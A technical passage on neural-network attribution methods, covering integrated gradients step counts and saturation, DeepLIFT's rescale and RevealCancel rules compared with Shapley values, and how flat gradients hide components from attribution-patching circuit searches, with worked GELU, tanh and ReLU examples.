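The factor outside the parentheses gets half the relevance, and the two inside share the rest. Integrated gradients with a reference of zero gives 8 to each factor under either grouping. Setting any one factor to zero makes the output zero, so leaving out one factor at a time would give each a score of 24.

You et al. also trained small attention networks without a softmax on images of digits. Attention in these networks is a product of three matrices, which can be grouped in two ways, and the two groupings gave attribution scores that did not fully correlate. Standard attention has a softmax between the two multiplications, which prevents this regrouping, and the paper only suggests that a similar problem may occur there. RelP mostly avoids this problem in a gated MLP layer, because freezing SiLU's gate leaves only two factors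 to divide the credit between.

The importance of this objection depends on what the explanation is for. Sundararajan and colleagues argue that training can arrive at either of two equivalent sets of weights for accidental reasons, such as the random starting point, and that explanations of a prediction should not depend on which one it reaches. This is persuasive for a loan applicant who wants to know which facts counted against the application, but less so for a researcher looking for circuits, who studies the implementation itself and would want different scores for networks that work differently inside. Even that researcher should worry when a change in the code alone alters the scores, as happens in Captum when GELU is written out by hand.

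Methods other than integrated gradients also satisfy implementation invariance. Sundararajan and colleagues cite a theorem that methods which integrate gradients along a path are the only ones that satisfy implementation invariance, completeness, linearity and zero credit for inputs that the function ignores. The straight path is the only single path that always gives equal credit to inputs with identical roles and values. They add that other methods, including Shapley values, also meet these requirements if averaging over several paths is allowed. In the squared-ReLU example, the requirements therefore allow both $(5/3,7/3)$ and $(2,2)$.

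### How many steps the integral needs

For most networks the integral has no convenient formula. (Butler and colleagues derive exact expressions for several common Gaussian process models, which are a different kind of predictor.) Sundararajan and colleagues approximate it by the gradient at $m$ evenly spaced points:

$$R_i\approx(x_i-\bar x_i)\,\frac1m\sum_{k=1}^m\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_i}\Big(\bar x+\frac km(x-\bar x)\Big).$$

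This is a right-endpoint sum because it uses the gradient at the far end of each step. Each point requires a forward and a backward pass.

When a GELU unit's pre-activation moves from −3 to 3, its output rises by exactly 3. Integrated gradients with ten steps adds the slopes at −2.4, −1.8 and so on up to 3, which total 5.512. Multiplying by the step length of 0.6 gives 3.31, which is 10% too high because the sum includes the slope at 3 (1.012) but leaves out the slope at −3 (−0.012). For this move, the error with $m$ steps is $3.07/m$, so it takes 21 steps to get within 5% and 103 to get within 1%.

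Taking the gradient at the midpoint of each step requires the same amount of computation as taking it at the right endpoint, and is usually far more accurate for a smooth curve. For a GELU moving from −1 to 2, where the output rises by 2.113, ten right-endpoint steps overshoot by about 0.17 and ten midpoint steps by about 0.001. *Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation* (Singhi and Swain, 2024) describes a way to choose the sample points to reduce the error, which Singhi and Swain report can cut computation by up to a factor of four.

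Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the total attribution within 5% of the true change in output, although they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation network. They recommend checking the total and adding steps if it is off. In *The Impact of Integration Step on Integrated Gradients*, Makino, Asazuma and colleagues (2024) tested this on the language models BERT and RoBERTa, which they had trained to classify news articles and film reviews. For 100 texts per combination of model and dataset, they measured the gap between the total attribution and the true change, as a percentage of the true change.

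For the larger BERT model on one news dataset, the error was within 5% for more than 60 of the 100 texts by 100 steps, and for 98 by 1,000 steps. Across all combinations, 95 to 100 texts reached that level by 1,000 steps. But a few errors were very large, some exceeding 700% even at 5,000 steps, and for some texts the error rose and fell sharply as the number of steps grew.

Makino and colleagues explain that this happens because the gradient is close to zero for most of the path and then becomes very large over a short stretch. An evenly spaced grid may miss that stretch or, if a point lands on it, count the large gradient as if it lasted a whole step. One text had its largest error at 270 steps and its smallest at 870, because a point on the finer grid landed on a spike that the coarser grid had missed. In the texts with large errors, the error was mainly in the scores of a few words, so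 it could change which words looked important.

Their remedy is to set the number of steps separately for each text, doubling it until the error settles. They define the ideal number of steps as the point where the error first reaches 5%, but it matters more that the error has settled, because a fluctuating error can pass through 5% by chance. A percentage can also exaggerate the problem when the true change in output is small.

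Fewer steps may be enough if only the ranking of the attributions matters. *Strengthening Interpretability* (2024) varied the number of steps for an image classifier and found that scores based on which pixels mattered most improved very little beyond about 32 steps. Those scores do not measure whether the attributions are the right size.

### Large gradients where the output is flat

Integrated gradients avoids the saturation problem of gradient times input because its path includes the region where the output changes. The path also includes the region where the output is flat. Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients*, found that this flat region often contributes more to the attribution than the rest of the path.

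One study split the path at the point where the output first passes 90% of its total change. By completeness, the attributions from before the split add up to 90% of the change, and those from after it add up to 10%. The study compared the overall size of the two sets of attributions on 2,500 photographs, using 200 steps and three image classifiers. For Inception-v3, the attributions from the later part were about 2.5 times as large. On average, the split came only 28% of the way along the path.

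The later attributions can be large and still have a small total because positive and negative values cancel. The output stays flat along the path as long as the weighted sum of the gradients is near zero, even if individual gradients are large. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) gives an example where the output barely changes over the last 70% of the path while the gradients remain large throughout. If these gradients reflect sensitivities largely unrelated to the prediction, they add noise to the attributions.

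Miglani and colleagues tested whether the early part of the integration path alone gives better explanations. They ranked pixels by attribution and blanked them out in two separate runs, one starting with the highest-ranked pixels and the other with the lowest-ranked. They then measured the gap between the two runs' outputs, which is larger when the ranking is better.

| Attributions from | Inception-v3 | ResNet-50 | VGG-19 |
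|---|---|---|---|
| Before the split | 0.284 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| The whole path | 0.249 | 0.146 | 0.128 |
| After the split | 0.157 | 0.088 | 0.081 |

The early part also changed less when the researchers added slight noise to the image. These results support the idea that the flat region mainly adds noise. However, stopping the path at 28% gives exactly the integrated gradients of the input that lies 28% of the way from the reference to the photograph. With a black reference, this input is a much darker version of the photograph. The truncated method therefore explains the score of the dark image, and using it to explain the score of the original requires assuming that the same pixels matter in both.

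How much the flat region contributes also depends on whether the output includes the final softmax. If $p$ is the class's softmax probability, including softmax multiplies the gradient of the class's score by $p(1-p)$. That factor is 0.25 at $p=0.5$ and 0.0099 at $p=0.99$, so softmax suppresses gradients from the part of the path where $p$ is close to 1. Miglani and colleagues note that softmax does not suppress gradients from the flat region in this way if the output levels off at a lower probability.

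The rescale rule uses only the values at the two ends of the path, not the gradients in between. It needs two forward passes and one backward pass, whereas integrated gradients with 100 steps needs 100 of each. A large but brief spike in the gradient affects the rescale rule only through the change in output it causes. This may make the rule less noisy, but Miglani and colleagues did not test DeepLIFT, so their results can't confirm it.

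Arora and colleagues argue for relevance patching (RelP) on similar grounds. RelP needs one backward pass, compared with ten for integrated gradients in their setup, and it did better in nearly all their circuit tests. They call integrated gradients noisy on deep models, citing Makino and colleagues, but Makino and colleagues measured the error from using too few steps. Adding steps usually reduces that error without changing the separate problem of large gradients in a flat region.

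### Integrated gradients for internal components

Sundararajan and colleagues defined integrated gradients for a network's inputs. To score a neuron or another internal component, a researcher has to choose which quantity to vary along the path, and Arora and colleagues compare three choices other researchers have made. Here $h$ is the component's activation on the actual input, and $\bar h$ is its activation on the reference.

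Conductance keeps the original path. It moves the inputs and counts the part of the output's change that passes through the component:

$$\int_0^1\frac{\partial S}{\partial h}\,\frac{dh}{d\alpha}\,d\alpha.$$

At each step, it multiplies the gradient by how much the component actually moved. It is complete over any set of components that together carry all of the inputs' influence and don't feed into one another, because the terms then add up to the output's rate of change.

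A version known as IG-inputs also moves the inputs, but averages the gradient first and multiplies by the component's whole change afterwards:

$$(h-\bar h)\int_0^1\frac{\partial S}{\partial h}\,d\alpha.$$

This method equals conductance if the component moves at a steady rate. Otherwise, the scores may not add up to the change in output. Arora and colleagues call the method a misspecified path integral but a reasonable approximation when the rate is nearly steady.

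IG-activations leaves the inputs at their actual values and moves only the component's own activation from $\bar h$ to $h$. For a single neuron, the integral is then exactly the output on the actual input minus the output with the neuron reset to $\bar h$. Activation patching measures the same effect with one patched forward pass and no integration error. Integration becomes useful when all the activations in a layer move together, because one set of passes then scores every neuron. Those scores add up to the effect of replacing the whole layer.

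The squared-ReLU example shows how far the versions can differ. Its output is $y=(x_1+h)^2$, where we treat $x_1$ and $h=x_2^2$ as the two components of the layer that feeds the output.

| Version | What moves | $x_1$ | $h$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conductance | the inputs | 5/3 | 7/3 | 4 |
| IG-inputs | the inputs | 5/3 | 5/3 | 10/3 |
| IG-activations, one at a time | one activation | 3 | 3 | 6 |
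| IG-activations, whole layer | both activations together | 2 | 2 | 4 |

IG-inputs falls short because $h$ moves fastest near the end of the path, where the gradient is largest. Moving one activation at a time counts the interaction between the components twice, because setting either component back to zero removes the interaction from the output. Moving the whole layer at once gives the same scores as the rescale rule, because only one activation function then lies between the moving activations and the output.

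Conductance is closest to the original method, and Arora and colleagues call it arguably the most principled of the three, but recent benchmarks do not use it. Integrated gradients reported for neurons or attention heads therefore may not have the completeness that Sundararajan and colleagues proved for inputs.

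## How should credit be split when a unit's inputs cancel?

For a single unit, every method described so far multiplies each input's part of the change in pre-activation, $c_i=w_i\,\Delta x_i$, by the same slope, so the inputs' credits are proportional to the $c_i$. The tangent and the secant give different totals but split them in the same proportions. Completeness doesn't require this proportional split, which is easiest to question when the $c_i$ have opposite signs.

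If a GELU unit has no bias, a reference of zero, and two inputs that contribute +4 and −3, its pre-activation is 1 and its output is 0.841.

| Method | Credit to +4 | Credit to −3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 4.33 | −3.25 | 1.08 |
| Rescale rule | 3.37 | −2.52 | 0.84 |
| Shapley value | 2.42 | −1.58 | 0.84 |

The constant gate gives the same credits as the rescale rule here because the reference is zero. The Shapley value is also complete, but it divides the output differently.

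### Adding the inputs one at a time

The Shapley value averages an input's effect over every order in which the inputs could switch on. For one unit with $n$ inputs, it is

$$\phi_i=\frac1{n!}\sum_{\text{orders}}\Big[f\big(\bar z+C_i+c_i\big)-f\big(\bar z+C_i\big)\Big],$$

where $C_i$ is the sum of the contributions that come before input $i$ in the order. With two inputs there are two orders.

| Order | Change from +4 | Change from −3 |
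|---|---|---|
| +4 first | $f(4)-f(0)=4.000$ | $f(1)-f(4)=-3.159$ |
| −3 first | $f(1)-f(-3)=0.845$ | $f(-3)-f(0)=-0.004$ |
| Average | 2.423 | −1.581 |

The −3 has almost no effect unless there is a positive input for it to cancel. The +4 raises the unit's output by 4 if it is added first, but by only 0.845 if it is added after the −3. The rescale rule credits the +4 with 3.37, which is four times the amount the output would fall if the +4 were removed.

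The proportional split is still defensible. Integrated gradients gives the same split, because it moves both inputs together from zero to their full values. In *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values of Local Components*, Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2019) connect integrated gradients to the Aumann-Shapley value, which they regard as fundamentally different from the ordinary Shapley value. The Aumann-Shapley value in effect divides every input into tiny pieces and averages over the orders in which the pieces can be added. The proportional split suits inputs that vary continuously, and the ordinary Shapley value suits inputs that are either present or absent.

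### RevealCancel

DeepLIFT has a second rule for activation functions, RevealCancel, which brings it closer to the Shapley value without going through every order. It sorts the contributions into two groups, with sums $\Delta z^+$ for the positive ones and $\Delta z^-$ for the negative ones, and averages the two orders in which the groups can be added:

$$\begin{aligned}
\Delta y^+&=\tfrac12\big[f(\bar z+\Delta z^+)-f(\bar z)\big]+\tfrac12\big[f(z)-f(\bar z+\Delta z^-)\big],\\
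\Delta y^-&=\tfrac12\big[f(\bar z+\Delta z^-)-f(\bar z)\big]+\tfrac12\big[f(z)-f(\bar z+\Delta z^+)\big].
\end{aligned}$$

The two parts add up to $\Delta y$. Within each group, credit is again split proportionally, with multipliers $\Delta y^+/\Delta z^+$ and $\Delta y^-/\Delta z^-$. In the example, each group has one input, so the credits are exactly the Shapley values. The multipliers are 0.606 for the positive input and 0.527 for the negative one, whereas the rescale rule uses 0.841 for both.

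Completeness seemed to require the secant slope for any method that handles an activation function by itself. RevealCancel avoids this because, as Chen and colleagues explain, it treats the weighted sum and the activation function as a single function of two grouped inputs, whereas the rescale rule treats them as two functions in succession. Shapley values do not settle which rule is better, because the result depends on whether the weighted sum and the activation function count as one component or two. Lundberg and Lee, in *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016), called DeepLIFT's rules "intuitive, but arbitrary" and proposed choosing each component's linearization by its Shapley values. DeepSHAP, which they introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), does this for components such as weighted sums, max pooling and activation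 functions with one input. But when a component has only one input, that input's Shapley value is the whole change in output, so an activation function handled by itself gets the same result as under the rescale rule.

Shrikumar and colleagues motivate RevealCancel with the minimum function, for which integrated gradients gives all the credit to the smaller input. A network can compute it as

$$\min(x_1,x_2)=x_1-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2).$$

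Let $y=x_1-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$, with $x_1=3$, $x_2=1$ and a reference of zero. The ReLU's input and output both go from 0 to 2, so the secant slope is 1, and the rescale rule passes back 3 for $x_1$ and −1 for $x_2$. Subtracting these from the direct contribution of $x_1$ leaves $3-3=0$ for $x_1$ and $0-(-1)=1$ for $x_2$. The smaller input gets all the credit, although raising $x_2$ alone would have left the output at zero. RevealCancel gives $\Delta y^+=\tfrac12(3+2)=2.5$ and $\Delta y^-=\tfrac12(0-1)=-0.5$ for the ReLU, and the same subtraction then gives each input 0.5.

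With GELU in place of ReLU, the network computes a smooth version of the minimum, which is 1.045 in this example. The rescale rule credits the two inputs with 0.07 and 0.98, and RevealCancel credits them with 0.45 and 0.60.

### More than two inputs

RevealCancel only approximates the Shapley values when a group contains several inputs. Chen and colleagues tested it on the function $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2+x_3+x_4+100)$, using 100 random sets of inputs between −1000 and 1000 and a reference of zero. They report that a variant of RevealCancel came much closer to the exact Shapley values than the rescale rule, and modestly closer than the original RevealCancel. Two cases worked by hand show how much the result depends on the inputs. Each cell shows the credit assigned to one positive input and one negative input.

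| Inputs | Rescale | RevealCancel | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| two at +1000, two at −1000 | 1000, −1000 | 525, −525 | 542, −542 |
| one at +1000, three at −1000 | 50, −50 | 500, −200 | 275, −125 |

In the first case, the inputs cancel exactly and RevealCancel is far better than the rescale rule. In the second, the ReLU ends up switched off, and RevealCancel overestimates the credits by as much as the rescale rule underestimates them.

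If all the contributions have the same sign, there is only one group, so RevealCancel reduces to the rescale rule and can miss interactions between inputs. Suppose a GELU unit has a bias of −3 and inputs that contribute 3 and 1. Neither input has much effect without the other. Both rules give credits of 0.63 and 0.21, while the Shapley values are 0.45 and 0.40.

*Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (Chen, Lundberg and Lee, 2021) describes the rescale rule as a Shapley calculation with one group of inputs and RevealCancel as the same calculation with two. Using more groups would help, but each added group doubles the number of combinations at which the activation function must be evaluated, and ten groups already have 1,024. Giving each input its own group would yield the unit's exact Shapley values, but a unit in a large language model can have thousands of inputs.

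### Groups that the researcher chooses

Murdoch, Liu and Yu (2018), in *Beyond Word Importance*, use the same averaging with groups chosen for their meaning. Their method, contextual decomposition, scores a phrase in a text that an LSTM has read. It splits every internal vector into a part that comes from the phrase alone and a part that involves the rest of the text, and carries both parts forward through the network. At a tanh function with two terms, the credit to the first is

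$$L(y_1)=\tfrac12\big[\tanh(y_1)-\tanh(0)\big]+\tfrac12\big[\tanh(y_1+y_2)-\tanh(y_2)\big].$$

This is RevealCancel's formula with "phrase" and "rest" in place of "positive" and "negative". If the phrase contributes 4 and the rest −3 to the input of a tanh, the output is 0.762. The formula gives the phrase a credit of 1.38 and the rest −0.62. A proportional split would give 3.05 and −2.28, even though the output of tanh can't change by more than 2. Shapley credits stay within that limit because each is an average of changes that the function can make.

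Each activation function in the LSTM takes a sum of at most four terms, so there are at most 24 orders in which to add them. When one term is a bias, Murdoch and colleagues use only the orders that put it first, because this improved their results. The other terms are then added to the bias, which is also DeepLIFT's starting point when the reference input is zero.

The method needs a separate run for each phrase, so scoring every word of a 40-word review individually takes 40 runs. The word scores may not add up to the output, because the method assigns products of a phrase term and an outside term to the rest of the text.

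In tests on film reviews, contextual decomposition's word scores had a correlation of 0.76 with the coefficients of a linear classifier, compared with 0.72 for integrated gradients and at most 0.51 for the other methods. On Yelp reviews its correlation was 0.52, while the other methods ranged from 0.34 to 0.56. It did better on phrases in which one part opposes another. In "used to be my favorite", it scored "my favorite" as strongly positive and "used to be" as strongly negative, whereas the other methods rated "favorite" neutral or negative. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the activation step, because contextual decomposition also handles the LSTM's products differently from the other methods.

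### From one unit to a whole network

Improving the credits at each unit can fail to improve the credits for the network's inputs, as it does in the three-unit GELU network used earlier to illustrate DeepLIFT.

| Method | $x_1$ | $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Rescale | 0.579 | 0.037 |
| RevealCancel | 0.545 | 0.071 |
| Shapley value of the whole network | 0.615 | 0.001 |

The last unit, C, receives a positive contribution from A and a negative one from B. RevealCancel therefore evaluates C with only A changed and with only B changed. But A and B both depend on $x_1$ and $x_2$, so switching on either input changes both, and neither combination occurs. RevealCancel works well when the positive and negative contributions depend on different inputs. For example, the rescale rule gave different answers for the equivalent ReLU networks $F$ and $G$, but RevealCancel gives the Shapley values, 1.5 and −0.5,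 for both. In a language model, the contributions to a unit usually depend on many of the same words, which is closer to the GELU example.

The survey *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) describes DeepLIFT's results as biased estimates of a network's Shapley values, and traces the bias to DeepLIFT's local approximations and the chain rule that combines them. An alternative called DASP had lower bias in one empirical study, but for n inputs it needs at least n evaluations of the model, and up to the order of n².

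RevealCancel can also assign large credits when a unit's output is close to zero. A GELU unit with contributions of +1 and −4 has a pre-activation of −3 and an output of −0.004. The rescale rule gives credits of 0.001 and −0.005, but RevealCancel gives 0.42 and −0.42. These larger scores are informative if the −4 is suppressing a real signal, but misleading if the unit is simply off and the +1 is noise. Shrikumar and colleagues recommend the rescale rule in the latter case.

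Their experiments support this. On handwritten digits, they used the scores to choose up to 20% of an image's pixels to erase so that a network would mistake one digit for another. RevealCancel's scores led to better choices of pixels than those of the other backpropagation methods, and substituting the rescale rule in various layers made the results worse. In one task on simulated DNA, the network had to detect whether a sequence contained the binding patterns of two proteins together. The rescale rule, integrated gradients and gradient times input sometimes missed one of the two patterns. Using RevealCancel in the fully connected layer fixed this, but the scores were less noisy with the rescale rule in the convolutional layers, where many units probably register only noise. These were small convolutional networks, so the results are weak evidence about GELU units in language models.

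RevealCancel is also harder to program than the rescale rule. It needs separate positive and negative sums, two more evaluations of $f$ at every unit, and two sets of multipliers in the backward pass. DeepLIFT's original software includes the rule, but according to the documentation page for Captum's *DeepLift*, that library supports only the rescale rule, with RevealCancel planned for later releases.

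### Keeping the two signs connected

In deep networks, treating positive and negative contributions separately can also produce an explanation that looks the same whichever class the researcher asks about. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2020) studies methods that replace the gradient with a modified backward signal. Several of these methods pass back only positive contributions, so each layer multiplies the signal by a matrix without negative entries. The paper proves that, under mild conditions, a long product of such matrices approaches a matrix of rank one, which turns every starting vector, whatever class it represents, into a multiple of the same vector.

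A two-by-two matrix shows how fast this can happen. Multiply the vectors $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ repeatedly by

$$\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

The cosine of the angle between the vectors rises from 0 to 0.80 after one step, 0.976 after two and 0.997 after three. If the upper-right entry is −1 instead of 1, they stay at right angles after every step.

Sixt and colleagues started the backward pass from pairs of random vectors on the image classifiers VGG-16 and ResNet-50, and measured how closely the vectors aligned. DeepLIFT was the only modified backpropagation method that didn't collapse the pairs toward a single direction. The basic form of LRP didn't collapse them either, but in ReLU networks it is equivalent to gradient times input. Sixt and colleagues attribute DeepLIFT's result to its rule for weighted sums, which keeps separate positive and negative signals but lets a negative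 weight pass credit from one to the other. When they removed this mixing, DeepLIFT collapsed the pairs as well.

The paper describes both of DeepLIFT's activation rules but doesn't specify which one the test used, so the test doesn't show that RevealCancel is better than the rescale rule. The practical lesson for the weighted sums is that an implementation of RevealCancel can use different slopes for positive and negative contributions, but it has to let the two signals mix again at every layer.

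## How far apart are the rules for saturated units and large changes?

When a unit's pre-activation barely changes, the tangent is accurate and the choice of rule matters little. The rules' estimates differ more when the change crosses a bend in the activation function. The table compares the true change in output with each rule's estimate, which is its slope times the same change in pre-activation. Attribution patching and relevance patching (RelP) use the slope at the start of the change, in the run that receives the patch. Gradient times input and ordinary relevance propagation use the slope at the end, because their change runs from the reference to the actual input.

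| Unit and move | True change | Tangent at start | Tangent at end | $f(z)/z$ at start | $f(z)/z$ at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GELU, −3 to 3 | 3.000 | −0.07 | 6.07 | 0.01 | 5.99 |
| SiLU, −3 to 3 | 3.000 | −0.53 | 6.53 | 0.28 | 5.72 |
| ReLU, −3 to 3 | 3.000 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| GELU, 0 to −3 | −0.004 | −1.50 | 0.04 | −1.50 | −0.004 |
| GELU, 3 to 4 | 1.004 | 1.012 | 1.001 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
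| tanh, 0 to 3 | 0.995 | 3.00 | 0.03 | 3.00 | 0.995 |
| tanh, −3 to 3 | 1.990 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 1.990 | 1.990 |
| tanh, 2 to 4 | 0.035 | 0.141 | 0.003 | 0.964 | 0.500 |
| Sigmoid, −3 to 3 | 0.905 | 0.27 | 0.27 | −0.09 | 1.91 |

The secant has no column because it gives the true change in every row, by construction. So does integrated gradients for a single unit, if it uses enough steps. (For tanh at zero, the table uses the limit of $f(z)/z$, which is 1.)

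In the first row, the tangent and the gate both estimate almost no change when computed at one end and about twice the true change when computed at the other. This is mainly because the unit is off at one end and on at the other, so a slope from either end describes only that end. GELU's smooth curvature is not the main reason, since ReLU's errors are nearly the same size.

The secant slope in the first three rows is exactly one half, and this follows from a symmetry of the gate. Split GELU into two parts:

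$$f(z)=\tfrac12 z+z\big(\Phi(z)-\tfrac12\big).$$

When $z$ changes sign, both factors of the second part change sign, so their product stays the same. The product is 1.496 at both −3 and 3, so only the straight part contributes to the change between them, rising from −1.5 to 1.5. The same argument works for any gate whose values at $z$ and $-z$ add up to 1, including SiLU's, but only for moves centred on zero. GELU's secant slope is 0.21 from −3 to 1 and 0.79 from −1 to 3.

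### Units that are flat at both ends

Tanh and the sigmoid level off in both directions. When a tanh unit's input moves from −3 to 3, its output changes by 1.99, but the tangent at either end predicts only 3% of that. Reversing the direction of patching therefore doesn't help, and neither does averaging the two tangents. The tangent at the midpoint predicts a change of 6. Averaging the gradients at the midpoints of five equal steps gives 2.01, which is within 1% of the true change.

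The ratio $f(z)/z$ is exact for two of the tanh moves because the line from the origin happens to pass through both endpoints. It is inaccurate when the unit is saturated in both runs. From 2 to 4 the output hardly changes, but the ratio predicts a rise of 0.96 if taken at 2 or 0.50 if taken at 4, because it measures the unit's whole output from zero rather than its response to the move. The tangent's percentage errors are also large there, but its absolute error is at most about 0.1.

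Transformers that use GELU in their MLP layers still have saturating units in attention, where a softmax turns scores into attention weights. Each score is the dot product of a query vector from the position that attends and a key vector from the position it attends to. Kramár and colleagues note that if only one key varies, that key's attention weight is a sigmoid of its score. Suppose a patch moves the weight from 0.01 to 0.99. The score must rise by 9.19, and the sigmoid's slope is 0.0099 at both ends, so the tangent predicts a change of 0.09 when the true change is 0.98.

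Kramár and colleagues compared attribution patching with real patching on Pythia-12B. Many of the important components that attribution patching ranked too low were keys and queries whose replacement changed an attention weight considerably, which is what saturation would produce. Their remedy recomputes the softmax with the patched key or query, which amounts to using a secant for that one operation, and uses the ordinary gradient through the rest of the network.

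Shrikumar and colleagues expected DeepLIFT to be especially useful in recurrent networks, where sigmoid and tanh units are common, but they left open how to apply it there. An LSTM also multiplies activations together, so it needs a rule for those products as well as correct slopes for its sigmoid and tanh units.

### Units that are flat at one end

GELU is flat only on the left, so whether a saturated GELU unit matters depends on the reference. At $z=-3$ its output is −0.004. Against a reference of zero, the unit contributes almost nothing, and a rule that assigns it almost no credit is right. But if the reference is a second prompt on which the unit was active, at $z=3$, its output has fallen by 3, and losing that signal may be why the two prompts get different answers. The tangent at −3 estimates this change as +0.07, and the gate estimates it as −0.01.

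Like attribution patching, RelP therefore largely misses the effect of turning on a GELU unit that is inactive in the receiving run, because its gate is 0.001 at an input of −3. If RelP predicts patching effects better than the gradient does, the reason must be something else, such as how it treats active units or normalization layers.

Linearizing at the active end instead overestimates the change, and this error has no fixed limit. The factor of two in the table comes from the symmetric move. If a unit moves between −9 and 1, its output changes by 0.84, but the tangent at 1 predicts 10.8 and the gate at 1 predicts 8.4. The overestimate grows as the other run lies further into the flat region, because the added distance increases the prediction without increasing the true change.

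GELU is almost straight for large positive inputs. When the input moves from 3 to 4, every rule in the table is within 1% of the true change. From 1 to 2, closer to the bend, the tangents are within 3%, but the gates are 24% and 12% too low. The rules agree only if both inputs are on the nearly straight positive side or the reference is zero. They disagree when an active unit is compared with an inactive one, as in the first row of the table.

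How often units cross the bend has to be measured. On handwritten digits, Shrikumar and colleagues found that integrated gradients did about as well as gradient times input, and inferred that saturation and threshold effects are uncommon in that data. This result is indirect and comes from a small image network, so it is weak evidence about language models.

### DeepLIFT's two examples

Shrikumar and colleagues use two small networks to argue against the gradient. The first has two inputs, either of which is enough to produce the full output. It can be written as

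$$h=\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x_1-x_2),\qquad y=1-h.$$

When both inputs change from their reference value of 0 to 1, $y$ rises from 0 to 1. The ReLU is off at the actual input, so the gradient with respect to each input is zero. The ReLU's pre-activation falls from 1 to −1 and its output falls from 1 to 0, so the secant slope is one half, and the rescale rule assigns 0.5 to each input. The second column replaces ReLU with GELU.

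| Score of each input | ReLU | GELU |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0 | −0.083 |
| Fall in output if that input alone is removed | 0 | 0.159 |
| Rescale rule | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In the middle row, removing either input from the ReLU network leaves the output at 1, so an exact intervention on one input at a time also gives zero. Shrikumar and colleagues note this and criticize perturbation methods for it too. The gradient therefore matches the single-input effect in this example, but neither shows that the inputs jointly account for the whole output.

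The one-input network of Sundararajan and colleagues, $1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, shows the gradient's error without this redundancy. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) gives a smooth case in which the true change is $1-e^{-5}\approx0.993$ but the local gradient is $5e^{-5}\approx0.034$. The function $1-e^{-5x}$ has these values when $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and the gradient is taken at 1. Removing the input would lower the output by 0.993, so here the gradient does get the effect of removal wrong.

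The second DeepLIFT example is a ReLU unit with one input and a bias of −10, so it outputs zero until $x$ exceeds 10. Gradient times input assigns nothing to the input just below this threshold, but just above it, at $x = 10+\varepsilon$, it assigns $10+\varepsilon$ to the input and −10 to the bias, although the output is only $\varepsilon$. With a reference of zero, the rescale rule assigns $\varepsilon$ to the input and nothing to the bias, so the input's attribution grows continuously from zero.

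With GELU in place of ReLU, the gradient no longer jumps, but the credit still climbs steeply over a short distance.

| $x$ | Output, which is also the rescale credit | Gradient times input | Constant gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.05 | −0.68 | 0.18 |
| 9 | −0.16 | −0.75 | 1.43 |
| 10 | 0.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| 11 | 0.84 | 11.92 | 9.25 |
| 12 | 1.95 | 13.02 | 11.73 |

Between $x=9$ and $x=11$, the output rises by 1, while gradient times input rises by 12.7 and the gate's credit by 7.8. Both rules give the bias a large negative credit that offsets most of the input's score in the total, but a user who looks only at the inputs does not see it.

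The threshold effect also appeared in the simulated DNA task of Shrikumar and colleagues. Scores from gradient times input jumped when the match between a sequence and a binding pattern reached a certain strength, then differed little between good matches and better ones. Some weak matches therefore got unduly high scores. Scores from DeepLIFT and integrated gradients rose more gradually as the match improved.

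### The case against the secant

Shrikumar and colleagues criticise plain gradients for describing only the behaviour at one input and not over a range. The secant has the opposite limitation. It describes the change between two runs, which does not guarantee that a small intervention at the present input would produce any of that change. For a tanh unit at 3, lowering the pre-activation by 0.1 lowers the output by only 0.001. The secant from zero has a slope of 0.33 and would predict a fall of 0.033, about thirty times too much. For a GELU unit at −3 with a reference of 3, the secant even has the wrong sign for a small step, since GELU slopes slightly downwards there.

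The problem also arises with larger steps, because patching one component may move a later unit only part of the way between the two runs. Suppose three earlier components each add 2 to a GELU unit's pre-activation, together moving it from −3 to 3. The secant assigns each component a third of the change in the unit's output, which is 1.

| Order in which a component changes | Pre-activation | Change in output |
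|---|---|---|
| First | −3 to −1 | −0.155 |
| Second | −1 to 1 | 1.000 |
| Third | 1 to 3 | 2.155 |

Activation patching that changes one component in the inactive run shifts the output by −0.155, while removing one component from the active run lowers it by 2.155. The secant gives 1, the average effect of changing a component first, second or third. This divides the whole change fairly but predicts either experiment poorly. The tangent is closer for these single patches, predicting −0.024 from the inactive end and a fall of 2.024 from the active end. To predict the single patch from the inactive run, a secant would have to run from −3 to −1, and each component would need its own secant.

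The rules measure different things about the same unit. The tangent gives the unit's response to a small change in its input. The secant apportions the difference between two chosen runs, as integrated gradients does along a path, while the ratio $f(z)/z$ apportions the output of a single run. The effect of replacing one component alone is a separate quantity, which all of these methods can only estimate.

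### How saturation hides components from a circuit search

A circuit search usually wants the effects of single replacements, and has too many candidates to test each one. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, count 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small, where an edge is a connection through which one attention head or MLP layer feeds another. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effect of replacing what passes along each edge. For an edge from $u$ to $v$, with output $a_u$ on the original prompt and $a'_u$ on the corrupted one, the score is

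$$(a'_u-a_u)\cdot\nabla_v L,$$

where $\nabla_v L$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input of $v$ on the original prompt. If the loss is flat at that point, the score is close to zero however much $a_u$ changes and however much the loss would change with it. Hanna and colleagues take this zero-gradient problem over from the literature on integrated gradients.

The output measure can cause the same problem even when no unit is saturated. A common choice is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the patched model's next-token probabilities differ from the unpatched model's. Before any patch, the divergence is at its minimum of zero, so its gradient is also zero and EAP gives every edge a score of zero.

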